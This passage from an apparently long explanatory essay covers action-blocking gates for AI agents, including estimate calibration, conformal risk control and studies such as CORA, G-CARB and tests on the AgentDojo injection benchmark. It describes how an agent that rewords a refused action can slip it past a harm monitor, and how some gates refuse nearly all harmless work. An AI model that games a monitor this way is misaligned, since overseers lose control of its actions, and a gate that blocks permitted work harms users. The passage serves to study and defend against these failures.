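An estimate of 0.5% has odds of 0.005025. Multiplying those odds by 24.75 gives 0.124, which is a probability of about 11%. The gate therefore allows the action, since the estimate is half its 1% threshold, even though the actual probability of harm is about eleven times the threshold.

The gate's miss rate and false-block rate stay the same, because the first is a share of the harmful actions and the second is a share of the harmless ones, but the user's net result changes. Of the 10,000 actions in the example, 2,000 are now harmful, and the gate lets through 8% of them, or 160. It also runs about 6,458 harmless actions. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, the user loses 15,840 and gains 6,458, so the earlier net gain of 7,200 becomes a net loss of about 9,400. The actions rated 0.1% do harm 2.4% of the time, so the gate should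 block even those.

Ordinary pessimism wouldn't prevent this. Tripling the estimates raises the lowest group only to 0.3%, so its actions still run. A markup large enough to stop them, more than tenfold, would also stop them in normal times, and the agent could then do nothing for the user. Correcting the estimates for the new share of harmful actions does help, and the formula makes this correction exactly if the operator knows that share.

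A calibrated estimate can also overstate harm, because test sets for guards often contain far more harm than real work does. Half of Hu's items were harmful, and Lek and colleagues convert LLaDA-Guard's score into a probability by assuming that unsafe and safe cases are equally common. If a guard is calibrated on such a mix and only 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, a score of 50% corresponds to a 1% chance of harm, and a score of 1% to about a 0.01% chance. A gate that used these scores without correcting them would block a great deal of harmless work. The best choice of guard also depends on how common harm is. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful content in Hu's tests, yet it had the lowest total loss when at most 5% of content was harmful and both kinds of error counted equally, because it raised so few false alarms.

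The operator has to find out that the mix has changed, and the share of actions that the gate blocks isn't enough to show this. In the example, that share rises from 20% to 34%, but it would rise just as much if the share of harmful actions stayed at 1% and the false-block rate went from 19% to 33%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) makes the general point that, without further information, a rise in the share of cases a guardrail flags could mean either more false alarms or more harm. To find out which, somebody has to check and label a sample of actions.

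*Available Guardrails* (2026) tested such repairs on classifiers that sort requests and abstain when unsure. When 30% of requests fell outside the classifiers' scope, a correction based on the true shares kept 93.5% of answers right, but the classifiers answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated shares, they answered 68.7% of requests, but only 86.7% of answers were right.

A change in the mix is the easy case, because the scores keep their meaning within each class. The same experiment also turned some confident, correct answers into errors. When 5% of these answers were changed, recalibrating on new labels still achieved 91.3% accuracy on about half the requests. When 10% were changed, no run could certify any threshold. Correcting for the mix also can't add information that the estimator lacks. *MASH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifying the risk of mass shootings, applied the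 correction with the true shares to a source where the classifier had identified none of the highest-risk cases, and the classifier still identified none.

Changes in harmless work can also cause more false alarms. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set a guardrail's threshold so that it raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new request templates and document formats, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. Methods such as conformal risk control can account for the size of the sample used to set a threshold, but they too need the new cases to resemble the old ones.

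### Choosing the action with the lowest estimate

An agent can usually do a job in several ways. If it prefers the ones that the gate rates as safe, it will tend to select actions whose risk the estimator has underestimated.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same problem in business decisions. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high. If three projects are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 projects, it averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The curse weakens only slowly when one option really is better. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the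 expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for projects whose true values are one standard deviation apart. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the curse to overfitting in machine learning, where a model chosen for its success on past data does worse on new data.

For a gate, the tempting option is the one with the lowest estimated harm. Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions, each with a 5% probability of harm, and the estimator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds. The log-odds of 5% are −2.94. The lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the middle, so the lowest estimate is typically about

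−2.94 − 2.5 × 0.8 = −4.94,

which is a probability of 0.7%. About two of the 100 estimates fall below 1%, and the chance that at least one does is 86%. The gate will therefore probably allow an action that is five times as dangerous as its threshold permits. With 1,000 possible actions, the lowest estimate would be about 0.4%.

These estimates are unbiased in log-odds, which means that for an action with a given risk, the errors average to zero. Calibration instead concerns all the actions that receive the same estimate. In the example, actions rated 0.7% do harm 5% of the time, so the estimates are badly calibrated even though they are unbiased.

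Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning a distribution of the risks one would expect before seeing the estimate. If the estimator knew that every action in the example had a 5% risk, it would ignore the noisy scores and report 5% each time. More realistically, suppose the true log-odds vary around −2.94 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Bayes' rule then gives a score the weight

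0.6² / (0.6² + 0.8²) = 0.36,

so the corrected log-odds lie 36% of the way from the average to the score. After averaging over the remaining uncertainty, a raw score of 0.7% becomes a probability of about 2.8%, and the gate blocks the action.

The corrected estimates are not subject to the curse because each one is the probability of harm given all the scores. Those scores also determine which action has the lowest estimate, so the fact that an action was chosen adds no information about whether it will do harm. The chosen action therefore does harm, on average, exactly as often as its estimate implies.

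This correction lowers high estimates as well as raising low ones. In the same example, a raw score of 30% falls to about 11%. It can still look like pessimism, because the low estimates it raises are the ones a gate would otherwise accept, and it raises them more where the scores are noisier. The correction depends on the prior, however, and a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it may only mask old mistakes. If the designer wrongly believes that the true log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.6, a raw score of 0.7% rises only to 1.3%. Bayesian estimates can fail more seriously when none of the models under consideration is right.

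### An agent that keeps trying

An estimator calibrated on ordinary proposals stays reliable when an agent picks the lowest estimate among many unrelated ordinary actions, but not when the agent submits many versions of the same action. Suppose an agent wants to delete a directory, with a 5% risk of destroying something important. It can propose a direct command, a script, or a clean-up job that includes the deletion. The risk is 5% in all three versions, but the estimator's error varies between them.

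With the same spread of errors, each version has about a 2% chance of scoring below the 1% threshold. After 35 versions there is an even chance that at least one has passed, and after 100 the chance is 86%. A low score is good evidence of safety for ordinary proposals, but it is poor evidence for an action that the gate has already refused dozens of times, because nobody calibrated the estimator on actions found by this kind of search.

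Some gates explain a refusal and invite a revised proposal, as in the OSGuard benchmark. An agent trained to finish its tasks may then learn which wording gets through, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Many revisions do make the action safer, as intended, so the estimator has to distinguish them from revisions that only describe the same action in a way that happens to lower the harm estimate.

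A fixed markup doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can keep trying new versions. Compensating for the lowest of 100 estimates takes a sevenfold markup on the odds of harm, and the lowest of 1,000 takes a thirteenfold markup. A better approach is to give the estimator the history of refused proposals. If it treated 100 versions as the same action and averaged their log-odds, the standard error would fall from 0.8 to 0.08, and the estimate would almost always lie between 4% and 6%. This works only if the errors are independent, because averaging doesn't remove an error that every version shares.

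A limit on the error for each action would also help. If no estimate were more than half a percentage point too low, no amount of searching could get an action with a risk above 1.5% past a 1% threshold. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026), which studies how organisations choose plans, derives a similar bound. It warns that a low average error in validation doesn't establish such a limit for options nobody has tried, which are the ones a search is likely to find.

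### Harms too rare to count

Even without a change in the mix or a searching agent, frequencies can't settle the risk of a very rare harm. Suppose an agent has performed a type of action 3,000 times and never done any damage. The highest risk that is still consistent with this record at 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which 3,000 harmless trials in a row would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.1%.

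As a rule of thumb, if no accident occurs in a set of trials, the upper bound on the probability of an accident is 3 divided by the number of trials. A bound of 0.1% is good enough for a gate with a 1% threshold. But if the possible harm is a million times as bad as a success is good, the threshold is about one in a million, and the operator would need about three million trials without an accident. The trials would also have to resemble the agent's future actions.

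Checking an estimator's calibration in this range is just as hard. If it rates a million actions at 1 in 100,000 each, it predicts ten disasters, and an operator can test that prediction only by allowing the actions and counting the disasters. So anyone who assigns a tiny probability to a catastrophe must rely on an argument, for example that the agent has no network access and a backup exists.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such an estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. A safety report gives P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right. The probability that matters is

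P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported risk.

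A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is a modest assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospitals give the wrong dose in 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it. Flaws can lie in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

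Their main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis considered "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of running the Brookhaven collider. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error, over a million times the risk it reported. It did contain one, because it used the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although observers can exist only where their planet has survived. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed and corrected this. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

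The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far greater than the estimated probability.

A flaw in a moderate estimate could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be much further above it than below it. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could also be flawed, but calculate that even someone who is 90% sure it is wrong should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

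### A floor under the estimate

This argument supports pessimistic estimates only when the estimated probability of harm is very low. The correction from Ord and colleagues adds only a small amount. They note that it might turn 0.001% into 0.002%, while an estimate of 10% would become 10.001%.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the gate's estimator is badly wrong in its reasoning about an action, and a 5% chance of harm if it is. The second term is then 0.05%. In the example of 10,000 actions, the estimates of 0.1%, 2% and 15% become 0.15%, 2.03% and 14.9%, and a gate with a 1% threshold makes the same decisions as before. Tripling the estimates would have given 0.3%, 6% and 45%. That distorts the moderate risks and still raises the tiny ones far too little, since three in a billion is no more credible than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues write that "it is not enough to make conservative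 estimates".

The correction therefore sets a floor for every estimate, in this case 0.05%. A well-calibrated estimator would already include it. The number is hard to choose because, as Ord and colleagues say of the collider, hardly anyone has a good idea how likely disaster is if the safety argument fails. An operator without even a rough figure can use the upper bound from experience, such as 0.1% after 3,000 harmless trials. That bound is pessimistic, but it falls as evidence accumulates and doesn't affect actions with a long record.

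A floor can still block every action. If a harm is so bad that the threshold is one in a million, no action with a floor of 0.05% will ever pass. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a version of this worry, that taking tiny probabilities seriously would forbid almost anything if the imagined disaster is large enough. It answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be fair for AI as a whole, but it doesn't help a gate that has to judge a routine command. Ord and colleagues have a more useful reply. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it might do so too, and the two possibilities cancel. By the same reasoning, the floor for a catastrophe should apply only to actions with some plausible route to it, such as sending instructions to a laboratory that synthesises DNA, and not to actions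 like renaming a photograph.

For actions that have such a route, independent arguments can lower the floor. The analysis that Mangano co-wrote argues first that any black holes the collider made would evaporate, then that stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous, and finally that if both claims are wrong, dangerous black holes would already have consumed stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers the cases in which the previous ones fail. If a gate used two checks, each with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws were independent, both would fail in 1 case in 10,000, and the floor would drop from 0.05% to 0.0005%. Two guards built from the same language model and trained on similar data would probably share many flaws, so adding the second would lower the floor much less.

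## What does conformal risk control guarantee for an agent's actions?

A gate that relies on calibrated estimates fails when the estimates are wrong. Conformal risk control uses labelled cases to find a threshold on the estimator's scores that keeps the rate of harm at or below a target, however inaccurate those scores are. This guarantee is narrower than it sounds, and most of the 2026 work on applying the method to AI agents dealt with the gap between what it guarantees and what an operator wants.

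### Choosing the threshold from labelled cases

The method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. To use it for a gate, an operator collects *n* past proposals, finds out which were harmful, and runs the estimator on all of them. For each possible threshold, the operator counts the harmful actions that the gate would have executed, and then picks the most permissive threshold at which

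(harmful actions executed + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target. The method guarantees that the next proposal has a probability of at most α of being a harmful action that the gate executes.

With 999 labelled cases and a target of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful actions, since (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 1%. With a target of 1 in 10,000, the operator needs at least 9,999 cases, because even a threshold that lets through no harmful actions gives 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* cases. With fewer cases, no threshold qualifies and the gate has to block everything.

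Suppose the labelled cases are the 10,000 actions from the earlier example.

| Threshold | Harmful actions executed | (Harmful + 1) / 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 0.09% |
| 2% | 40 | 0.41% |
| 15% | 100 | 1.01% |

A target of 0.1% gives a threshold of 0.1%, and the total is 7,200, as before. A target of 0.5% gives a threshold of 2%, and the total falls to 5,600. The method ignores the value of a harmless action and the damage from a harmful one, so it allows more harm whenever the target permits it. A target of 1% would hardly restrict the agent, because only 1% of its proposals are harmful.

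The scores don't have to be probabilities. If the developer multiplies them all by five, the conformal threshold also rises fivefold and the same actions run, so the uniform inflation that cost the games studio money in the earlier example has no effect here. But the method doesn't turn the scores into probabilities. An action with a score of 2% may do harm 0.1% of the time or 30% of the time, so an operator who wants to weigh *B* against *L* for that action still needs a calibrated estimate.

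### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the labelled cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Proposals drawn independently from the same distribution satisfy this assumption.

If the operator already knew whether the new action was harmful, they could choose the most permissive threshold under which the agent executes at most α(*n* + 1) harmful actions across all *n* + 1 cases. This threshold would depend on which cases are in the collection but not on their order. The new case is equally likely to be any of them, so the probability that its action is both harmful and executed would be at most α.

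The real operator doesn't know the new action's label, so the formula adds 1 to the numerator to cover the worst case, in which the action is harmful and runs. This makes the real threshold at least as strict as the imaginary one. A stricter threshold can't let more harmful actions run, so the limit still holds.

The method is therefore slightly pessimistic, but less so as cases accumulate. Angelopoulos and colleagues also proved that the expected rate of harm is at least α − 2/(*n* + 1) if the cases are independent, the scores have no ties and harm is common enough for the limit to matter. With 999 cases and a 1% target, the expected rate is then between 0.8% and 1%.

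Exchangeability fails when the mix of proposals changes, and also when an agent rewords a refused action until it passes.

### What the average hides

The limit applies to the average over all the sets of labelled cases that the operator might have drawn, so a threshold chosen from any one set can have a true rate of harm above the limit. With 999 independent cases, a 1% target and no tied scores, there is about a 46% chance that the true rate is above 1% and about a 7% chance that it is above 1.5%.

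Angelopoulos and colleagues saw the same spread when they used the method on images of gut polyps, with a target of missing at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have exceeded 10%, and an operator who calibrates a gate once could get one of those.

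The guarantee also averages over different kinds of action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the fields that an agent fills in when it uses a tool, such as the recipient and body of an email. Text from an untrusted web page may reasonably influence the body, but it should never determine the recipient. Recipients, payment accounts and similar targets made up about 12% of the fields in the paper's data. If all the violations fall in those fields, an overall rate of 1% means a rate of 1%/0.12, or about 8%, among them. In one test, a gate meant to keep the overall violation rate to at most 10% achieved 2.9%, but let through every target field that an attacker had altered.

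To avoid averaging across types of field, Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type. With a 1% target for the recipient type, violation rates were between 0% and 0.3% across six language models. However, the score used in this test had access to the attacker's text, which no real gate would have. Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for each threshold. Credentials such as passwords appeared at most 22 times in the labelled data, so the lowest target the method could certify for them averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues pool such rare types, which brings back some of the averaging.

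### Harm among the actions that run

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. One model scores every proposed tap, swipe or typed text given the user's original goal, and the gate runs the action if the score is at or below the conformal threshold. A second model examines each blocked action and recommends asking the user, reconsidering or aborting.

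Feng and colleagues write that a target of 1% means no more than 1% "of autonomous actions" are harmful, but their formula limits the share of all proposals that are both harmful and executed. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and a strict gate lets 50 of them run, 10 of which do harm. Those 10 are 1% of the proposals, which meets the target, but 20% of the actions that ran. The gap between the two rates can grow as the gate gets stricter.

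The test used 150 harmful phone tasks and 150 harmless ones. On the harmful tasks, the harm rate was 4.37% with the gate and 3.58% for AutoGLM, a phone agent, without any gate. The gated system scored 80% on a measure of whether it handled each task correctly, compared with 44% for AutoGLM, and its rate of unnecessary interventions on the harmless tasks was 0.42%. The gate's failure to reduce harm doesn't contradict the theorem, because people wrote the test tasks independently of the data that set the threshold, and the guarantee doesn't extend to a new source of tasks.

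Controlling the rate of harm among executed actions requires different mathematics, because a stricter threshold can raise that rate. Suppose a strict threshold allows only one action, which turns out to be harmful, so the rate is 100%. A looser threshold that also allows 99 harmless actions lowers the rate to 1%. The last step of the proof fails because it relies on stricter thresholds always being at least as safe. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that their original rule can then miss its target by almost any amount.

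*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) explains that every candidate threshold is another chance for an unsafe setting to look safe in the sample, and the rule accepts the first one that does. This is the optimizer's curse applied to thresholds instead of actions. The paper proves that with *m* candidate thresholds and *n* cases, the expected excess over the target is at most of the order of √(log *m* / *n*), and that for this rule the order can't be improved in general. For 100 thresholds and 1,000 cases, the bound is 5.6 percentage points. An operator can compensate by aiming lower, but with a 1% target the correction is at least as large as the target until there are about 32,000 cases.

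Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gets a better bound for the rate among executed cases by measuring how stable the threshold is. Rank the cases by score, remove one, choose the threshold again, and note how many places the cut-off moves. Let *K* be the largest such move over all the cases. The error rate then exceeds the target by at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[*K*] / (*n* + 1).

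With 999 cases and a 1% target, this is about 0.2 percentage points per place. A scorer that separates harmful cases from harmless ones tends to give a stable cut-off, and the operator can estimate E[*K*] by resampling the data. Unlike in the original method, the size of the guarantee now depends on the quality of the scores.

A similar problem arises when blocking an action does harm, as with the agent that should cut off an intruder. If the loss includes the damage from waiting, a stricter threshold can increase the loss, so the standard guarantee doesn't apply.

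### From single steps to whole episodes

An episode is one run of an agent at a task, from the first action to the last. If each action the agent proposes has a 1% chance of being both harmful and executed, an episode of 50 proposals has about a 40% chance of including at least one harmful executed action when the steps are independent. If they are not independent, the chance could be as high as 50%.

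*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text in an agent's tools to redirect the agent to their own goal. The paper used 984 recorded episodes from each of two language models, half to set the threshold and half to test it, and repeated the split 200 times. One gate controlled the rate of harm per executed step.

| Agent and target | Harm per step with gate | Episodes with harm, with gate | Episodes with harm, no gate |
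|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

This gate met its target in all four rows but prevented no measurable harm in three of them. The harm rate per step can be low even when an episode includes a harm. For example, one leaked password in a 40-step episode is a rate of 2.5%.

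Yu and colleagues' own method counts each episode as a single case. A ledger records whether any harm has occurred, and the gate ends the episode at the first proposal whose score exceeds the threshold. Harm before the stop still counts. The threshold comes from the usual formula, but counts harmful episodes instead of harmful actions. Only the episodes have to be exchangeable, so the steps within an episode may depend on each other in any way. With a 5% target, harm occurred in 3.5% of Qwen2.5's episodes and 4.1% of Qwen3's. The limit covers only the harms the ledger records, and nobody has independently checked its labels.

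The gate reduced Qwen2.5's task completion rate from 44% to less than 1% at a 2.5% target. It stopped Qwen3 in practically every episode at both the 2.5% and 5% targets.

Some refusals of harmless actions are unavoidable when the gate can't tell them from harmful ones. Suppose an agent sends emails to an outside address, 20% of which contain private data, and the estimator gives them all the same score because its only input is the address. If the gate lets through a share *q* of both kinds of email, the rate of leaks is 0.2*q*. A 1% target requires *q* to be at most 5%, so the gate must refuse at least 95% of the harmless emails. Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, a gate that can't tell the two kinds apart must refuse at least a share 1 − α/*p* of harmless cases, where α is the target and *p* is the share of cases that are harmful.

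They illustrated this with 80 artificial episodes in which an agent leaks private data and 240 similar but harmless ones. A gate given only the current action stopped every leak but also two thirds of the harmless episodes. Giving the estimator the full history still left one third of the harmless episodes stopped, because unrelated private records raised their scores. G-CARB gives the estimator only the records connected to the proposed action, and it stopped none of the harmless episodes. On the AgentDojo recordings, however, the same number of randomly chosen records worked about as well, so the benefit there seems to have come from a shorter history.

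*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) states that, for any fixed information about a proposal, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, and no choice of threshold or combination of judges can go below it. Conformal calibration picks a point on or above the curve of these minimum rates, and lowering the curve requires better information about the proposal.

### When the data force the gate to block everything

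Ray's safety certificate limits the miss rate, so it uses only harmful examples to set the threshold. For an episode of *H* steps and a target δ for the whole episode, the gate may miss at most a fraction δ/*H* of harmful proposals. The per-step miss probabilities then sum to no more than δ, whether or not the steps are independent. With 50 steps and a 5% target, the permitted miss rate is 0.1%, which requires at least 999 harmful examples. Calibrating on whole episodes removes the division by *H*, which lowers the minimum to 19 episodes.

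If there are too few examples, the certificate remains valid but the gate blocks everything. Ray tested 23 language models as judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them malicious, using half the data to set each threshold. With a 5% target, all 23 thresholds blocked every instruction. Any judge would have given this result, because half of the 35 malicious instructions is only 17 or 18 examples, and even 18 can't certify a target below 1/19, or 5.3%. With a 10% target, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

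A second theorem concerns what happens after a gate blocks an action. Ray describes two agents that behave identically without a gate and whose proposals a judge scores equally well. After a block, one agent stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. The two look the same in recordings made without a gate, so those recordings can't show how much a gate would have to block to keep each agent safe. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by ending the episode at the first block. Their results wouldn't apply to a gate that explains why it blocked an action and invites another attempt.

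In a small model where an agent may retry once, Ray calculated the cost of keeping the risk of an unsafe episode at 5%. The cost was 0.55 for the best policy that uses earlier proposals and scores, and 1.14 for the best fixed threshold. This supports giving the gate the history of refused proposals, at least where the agent's reaction to a refusal is known.

Ray then ran a real agent through 949 episodes with each of two gates. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A gate with a small judge cut that to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. A gate with a larger judge blocked only 12% of calls, but 30 attacks succeeded. In a paired comparison on 389 tasks, the larger judge's gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 22 succeeded only with the gate. Ray takes those 22 as evidence that blocking changed what the agent did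 next.

### Adjusting caution after every outcome

Conformal decision theory, a framework from 2024, does without exchangeability. It doesn't fix the threshold in advance. It adjusts a degree of caution, λ, after each step:

λ(*t* + 1) = λ(*t*) + η(loss(*t*) − α).

The loss is 1 if the step did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the target harm rate, and η sets how much λ changes after each step. With η = 0.1 and α = 10%, a harmful step raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so it takes nine harmless steps to cancel one harmful step.

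The proof is an exercise in bookkeeping. Adding up the adjustments over *T* steps shows that the total loss minus α*T* equals the overall change in λ divided by η. Suppose the agent does no harm at all once λ reaches some level λ*. Then λ can never rise more than one adjustment above λ*, and if it starts at λ₀, the average loss after *T* steps is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / *T*.

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, so a change in the mix of proposals doesn't break it.

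*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses this rule to decide how much weight an agent gives to its overseers. The overseers are several weaker models that score each possible action and a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's. The agent picks the action that maximizes its own utility minus λ times the penalty. When λ is large enough, it always picks the baseline. The rule sets λ based on the harm that occurs, so the designer doesn't have to choose how pessimistic to be.

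They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for harm, deception, theft and other ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The loss counted only violations that the player could have avoided by choosing another available action. These are the averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game:

| Policy | Violation rate | Reward |
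|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates followed the targets fairly closely. At the 15% target, oversight cut violations by about two fifths without reducing reward, but at the 5% target the agent earned little more than it would have by always playing safe. Violations exceeded the 5% target, but stayed well within the bound. If λ* is 0.8, the bound allows an extra nine percentage points after 100 steps, and this margin shrinks only as the game continues.

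### Does a long-run average suit irreversible harm?

A long-run average suits harms that an operator can absorb and learn from, such as a wasted payment or a badly worded email. It suits irreversible harm poorly, because the rule becomes stricter only after a harm and relaxes after every harmless step. A long quiet period therefore leaves the agent with less and less supervision until something goes wrong. Starting at the fully safe level λ* doesn't prevent this. The bound then allows a total loss of α*T* + 1 over *T* steps, and with a target of 1 in 10,000, the extra 1 permits one catastrophe, which may come early.

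Overman and Bayati show that discovering losses up to *D* steps late raises the bound on the average loss by *D*/*T*, which allows up to *D* additional harms in total. They write that their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions. The method also assumes that the baseline action is always harmless, which isn't true where doing nothing is dangerous.

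Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, object to long-run averages even for less serious errors. They consider a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of its medical chatbot's released answers to fail a rule-based check. A cluster of failures in the first thousand answers breaks the contract, however good the next hundred thousand are. So they want the error rate among released answers to stay within a limit at every moment.

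The method keeps a running score for each candidate threshold. The score starts at 1 and changes like the winnings of a gambler who keeps betting that the threshold is safe. If the gambler always stakes the same proportion, 0.5, and the limit on the error rate is 5%, each good answer that the threshold would release multiplies the score by 1.025, and each bad one multiplies it by 0.525. If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. At a higher error rate, it shrinks on average. In both cases, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, by Ville's inequality.

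An operator can therefore check the score after every answer and approve the threshold as soon as the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of approving an unsafe threshold. Reaching 20 takes 122 good answers if there are no bad ones, and each bad answer cancels the gain from about 26 good ones. Khosravi and Huo adapt the stake to the results so far, require a higher score because they test many thresholds at once, and use the most permissive threshold approved. In their tests, their method was the only one of ten that kept to its limit and still released answers in every setting.

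The proven limit is α plus a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of answers released. After 100 answers, such a margin is still on the order of ten percentage points, so protection is weakest in the early period that worries the hospital. The proof also assumes that the error rate rises with the score and that safe thresholds don't become unsafe too quickly. The method is harder to apply to an agent because it requires knowing whether withheld answers were good. A rule-based check can examine an answer without releasing it, but a blocked action usually has no outcome to examine.

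### Planning for the worst case in a prediction set

All of these methods limit how often harm occurs, and treat one harm much like another. An agent may instead care about how bad the outcome could be. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) argue that such an agent needs a prediction set, which is a list of possible outcomes that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. Conformal prediction, the older method that conformal risk control generalises, builds these sets from exchangeable data.

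Calibrated probabilities are enough for an agent that wants the best average result. Kiyani and colleagues consider an agent that instead wants the highest payoff it can count on with probability 1 − α, known in finance as the value at risk. They prove that if the agent knows only the prediction set, and α is below one half, the best policy is to choose the action whose worst payoff over the outcomes in the set is highest. No other policy has a better guarantee across all the probability distributions that fit the set.

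Although a list of outcomes contains less information than their probabilities, Kiyani and colleagues also prove that even an agent that knew every probability could achieve its best value at risk by planning for the worst case in a suitable set. The set has to be designed around the agent's payoffs, so one standard set won't serve every user equally well.

Suppose an agent wants to run a clean-up script and can also make a backup first or do nothing.

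| Action | All goes well (96%) | Some files lost (3%) | Disk wiped (1%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run now | 1 | −20 | −1,000 | −9.6 |
| Back up, then run | 0.5 | 0.3 | −5 | 0.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 98% coverage, the set contains the first two outcomes. The worst payoffs are −20 for running the script at once, 0.3 for making a backup and 0 for doing nothing, so the agent makes a backup. With 99.5% coverage, the set also contains the wiped disk, and the agent does nothing. With 95% coverage, the set contains only the first outcome, so the agent runs the script at once, which is by far the worst choice on average. Planning for the worst case in the set can be more reckless than maximising the average payoff, because it ignores every outcome outside the set, however bad.

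The same thing happens when the only question is whether an action will do harm. If the set must have the required coverage for each action separately, it can leave out harm whenever the probability of harm is at most α. The worst-case rule then becomes an ordinary gate with a threshold of α, regardless of the size of *L*. With 95% coverage, it allows an action with a 2% risk of harm even if that harm would destroy a company.

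An operator worried about a particular disaster must set coverage high enough to keep it in the conformal prediction set. If the disaster has a one-in-a-million probability, coverage must exceed 99.9999%, and the set needs about a million labelled cases to rule out any outcome at that level.

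## Why does offline reinforcement learning assume the worst about what it has not seen?

Offline reinforcement learning penalises each action more heavily the less evidence there is about it, and a single threshold cannot reproduce this kind of caution.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, collects rewards, and improves its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. An offline learner can't try actions, so it has to produce a policy from a fixed record of past situations, actions and rewards. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives medicine and driving as examples. Hospitals and car makers have large records, but experimenting on patients or in traffic is expensive and dangerous.

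### Why the highest estimate is often the least reliable

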